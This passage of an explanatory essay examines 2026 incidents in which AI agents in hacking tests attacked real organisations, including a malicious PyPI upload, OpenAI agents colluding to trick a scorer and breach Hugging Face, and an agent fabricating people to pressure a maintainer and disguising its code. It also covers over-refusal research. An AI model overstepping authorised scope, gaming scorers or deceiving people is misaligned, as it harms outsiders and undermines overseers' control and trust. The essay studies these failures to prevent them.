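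Even the direction of the effect should depend on the task. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to behave well, but a model ordered to break into a practice computer has a reason to go ahead if it thinks the computer is a simulation. In 2026, several models with such orders broke into real computers.

### Claude models on the open internet

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's task in each run was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computer. Anthropic had told it that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because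 of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that claim, which had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, after a longer investigation. The three models had made rather different mistakes. The investigation also found a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic has not yet examined as closely.

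During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It recognised that the company was real, but wrongly assumed it was the authorised target, because the name matched and the company could be reached from the exercise network. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This suggests that it had misjudged what it was allowed to attack, rather than simply ignored the limit.

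An OpenAI model made much the same mistake in a test built by the same firm. According to OpenAI (2026), the model broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as its fictional target, apparently mistaking the site for part of the simulation.

Another Claude model, an internal research model, lost its target when the practice computer shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and tested whether it was real. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public store of files was missing and some replies seemed too fast. The model decided it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. It then attacked neighbouring computers, which it took for other competitors' targets. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

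Anthropic replayed the run from around that point, changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Replays in which the model stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company's details look fictitious | 0% |
| The model's reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Its reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | 100% |
| Its reasoning begins by stating that the situation is simulated | 0% |

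This is better evidence of a cause than the blackmail figures, because the researchers supplied the belief. However, a sentence placed at the start of the model's own reasoning may also hint at what to do next. The first row shows that the original stop was partly luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have needed about 130 actions to have a better than even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances were independent. If they weren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

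### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest of the three to interpret. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, it ran into a defence against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be an attack and not acceptable, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It didn't recognise the security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the scene. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

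Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run without the rest of the story. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement for only about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest. The research model showed a milder form of this bias while it was testing the internet, judging 66% of results to be evidence of a real system out of context and 31% in context. Both models could therefore recognise the cues, but used them much less once they had a frame that explained them. Mythos 5 found a separate excuse for each oddity. The woman at the window could have dismissed four suspicious cues in the same way, even though they were damning together.

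It is less clear whether Mythos 5 misread its situation or had some idea of the truth and disregarded it. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The model seems to have recognised the risk when it decided to publish, then stopped recognising it as the run continued.

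In other replays, just before the model committed to a course of action, the researchers strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Yet it acted outside the test about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It gave up its original route only when the results included an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

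Mythos 5 may have treated anything short of certainty as permission. Anthropic describes the fault as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also searched the model's internal activity for doubts that its written reasoning left out, and found some signs of them, but considers this evidence weak.

### The Hugging Face attack

An attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looked at first like another misunderstanding. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. The later report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) supports a different conclusion. It is based on about 1,300 transcripts, which two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent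 six days examining at OpenAI.

The agents correctly identified their setting as a cybersecurity test with an automatic scorer. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only one specific weakness in each target program, but exploiting that weakness was impossible in an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

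Many of the agents also understood that they were crossing a limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

The agents' important mistake was believing that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained illegitimately. It didn't check, so they could have passed with the illegitimate answers they had already worked out. Understanding the test correctly might therefore have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but only by making it easier to cheat.

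Few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger to ask for access to data. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. One of them reasoned that reporting some exposed passwords wasn't its task. A bystander may similarly recognise an emergency but leave it to somebody else.

Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether the agents understood that they were doing something unintended. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the material, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents. That bias would tend to hide deliberate rule-breaking, so it doesn't weaken the main finding. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the actions as misaligned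 with the goals of the assigned tasks.

People at OpenAI had misjudged the situation too. OpenAI's technical report describes an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff traced it to agents using an internal software store as a message board and a way into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity disabled the store, but the managers responsible for security still did not realise how important the messages were.

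### Real people in a practice exercise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access open in its own tests so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

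OpenAI reports that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but didn't specify how the agents could use the internet. An agent could therefore know that the project's maintainer was not one of its targets but have read no rule about contacting him.

AISI reports that when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent behind it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The agent may have known it was deceiving a real person, but it could equally have been trying to fool a character in a game.

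AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, and calls the evidence so far mixed. Some prompts contained an error that led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the error doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

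### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing how Claude should think and behave, gives advice on situations like these. It warns that a model will meet obstacles during long tasks and may be tempted to reason towards whatever conclusion lets it finish. It says Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, or that a safeguard or limit doesn't apply. Claude should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real, and err on the side of caution. It may also report that it can't see how to do the task as specified. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released months later, did nearly the opposite, which shows that a model won't always follow such advice.

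OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, deals with doubtful cases mostly through scope. An agent should keep to an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must check with someone. When instructions are unclear, it should weigh the potential harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. It should be readier to check before doing something it can't easily undo. This guidance fits Opus 4.7's mistake better than Anthropic's advice does, because that model had already correctly identified its target as real.

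One could instead leave everything to the model's judgement. Suppose that an attack is worth 1 if the target is simulated and does harm of 1,000 if it is real, and that p is the probability that it is real. The attack is then worthwhile only if

1 − p > 1,000p, or p < 1/1,001

which is about 0.1%. When researchers interrupted Mythos 5 shortly after it had noticed signs of the real internet, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was continuing, it lowered this to between 1% and 2%, or less. Even 1% is ten times the threshold. The model pointed out that its next step, opening a throwaway account, wasn't harmful in itself. But these numbers would still have ruled out the attack that the account was for. The model didn't need to find out whether the internet was real, only to take its own doubt seriously.

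This kind of judgement is only as good as the estimate of p, and a model that explains away every cue can always get p below the threshold. Acting as if the stakes were real avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the estimate. It also gives developers more informative test results, since the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The drawback mainly affects tests of dangerous skills. If a model refused to attack practice computers in case they were real, its developer might conclude that it couldn't attack them.

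A fixed rule to attack only the systems that the task names avoids some of this drawback. It allows an attack on a practice computer and forbids one on a stranger's, and the agent can follow it without deciding whether either is real. However, someone has to list the systems, and a name can be ambiguous, like Hart's "vehicle". Opus 4.7 could have claimed to be following the rule, since the real company had the same name as the target. It is probably best to set a fixed rule for anything that could affect outsiders and leave the rest of the task to the agent's judgement. Even then, a rule does little to stop agents that knowingly cross a limit, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

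### Stating the scope clearly

None of the prompts in the Claude incidents specified which systems the model could attack. Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept the models off the internet. It later tested this by replaying the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions, with a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| When the model received the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
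|---|---|
| Immediately before acting | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| Never | 0% |

The reminder clearly helped, but its effect more than halved within three turns, and these runs had hundreds or thousands of actions. Stating the limits at the start of a task might therefore do little by the end. However, the replays began after the model had already gone wrong, and a model that had known the limits from the beginning might never have done so. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent actions give it a kind of momentum. If so, the system that runs the agent should repeat the limits just before any risky action, which adds little more than some text.

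A barrier is more useful than a reminder when an agent understands the limit and is trying to get round it. AISI is now building finer controls on which parts of the internet its agents can reach. Stricter controls may also block harmless tools that an agent needs, a problem AISI had tried to avoid by opening internet access.

### Asking or stopping

Many of these agents had a task they couldn't complete and no obvious way to say so. In one of its replays, Anthropic told the research model that if the test environment had failed, it could use a command to end the task, as long as it gave a valid reason, and that it would lose nothing by doing so. The model gave up within four turns every time when replayed from the point where its target shut down, but within ten turns only 40% of the time when replayed from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real. An exit therefore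 works best when offered early, before the agent has found a theory that lets it carry on.

An agent that can talk to a person can ask for information it lacks. In 2025 Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave programming agents tasks with missing information. The agents did much better when they could ask for it, but they had difficulty telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. An agent that can't tell the difference will either fail to ask or ask too often.

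An agent that asks for permission too often wastes people's time and can make their answers worthless. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, but someone who has approved fifty in a row may not read the next one.

The incidents are also rare enough to make false alarms a problem. Suppose an agent had stopped to ask in five of the six runs that ended in break-ins, and in 1% of Anthropic's other 141,000 runs. It would have interrupted about 1,410 harmless runs to prevent five break-ins. That seems worthwhile in a test of hacking skills, where a needless pause takes a few minutes of somebody's attention, but an office that used an agent to sort invoices would probably turn the questions off.

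Needless refusals have a similar cause. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, refused more than a third of them outright. Any system that relies on surface similarity can make this mistake, and more caution will make the mistake more common.

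### Noticing that nothing fits

An agent might also check whether its situation resembles anything it knows, as a person could in the exemplar model by tracking total similarity. The obvious method, estimating how probable an input is, can fail badly. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained programs on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a picture was. The programs gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, a kind of picture absent from their training data, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

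The Claude incidents would have been difficult for this kind of check to catch. The real internet is familiar to language models. Realistic exercises were familiar to these models too, and they could interpret almost any cue as part of one. The unusual feature was the combination of a supposedly sealed test and evidence that it wasn't sealed.

A more promising check is to have a fresh copy of the model look at the evidence, since copies of Mythos 5 recognised much that the original had explained away. But those copies saw results from a run that had really reached the internet. Researchers would also have to show them results from a realistic simulation to learn how often they raise false alarms. A second reader can also be misled by the original's reasoning. One of Anthropic's automated monitors missed the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.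 Filters that block dangerous actions as they happen did better. The filters Anthropic uses against hacking in a public model would have stopped all three of the main incidents, and those in its programming agent would have stopped two.

### Training on mixed signals

Varied practice helped Landman's pilots deal with a surprise, and it can help programs too. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin after training, the program ran past it to the end. The program made this mistake much less often when they put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, so that the end of the level was not always where the coin was.

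After the incidents, Anthropic built its first hacking exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain part of the improvement, because adding more varied exercises in good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But it didn't find a single cause of the original problem, and the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in other ways.

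The comparison has another weakness. Every time the newer models did something harmful in this exercise, they had first stated that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right. This makes it hard to tell from the exercise what they would do on the real internet.
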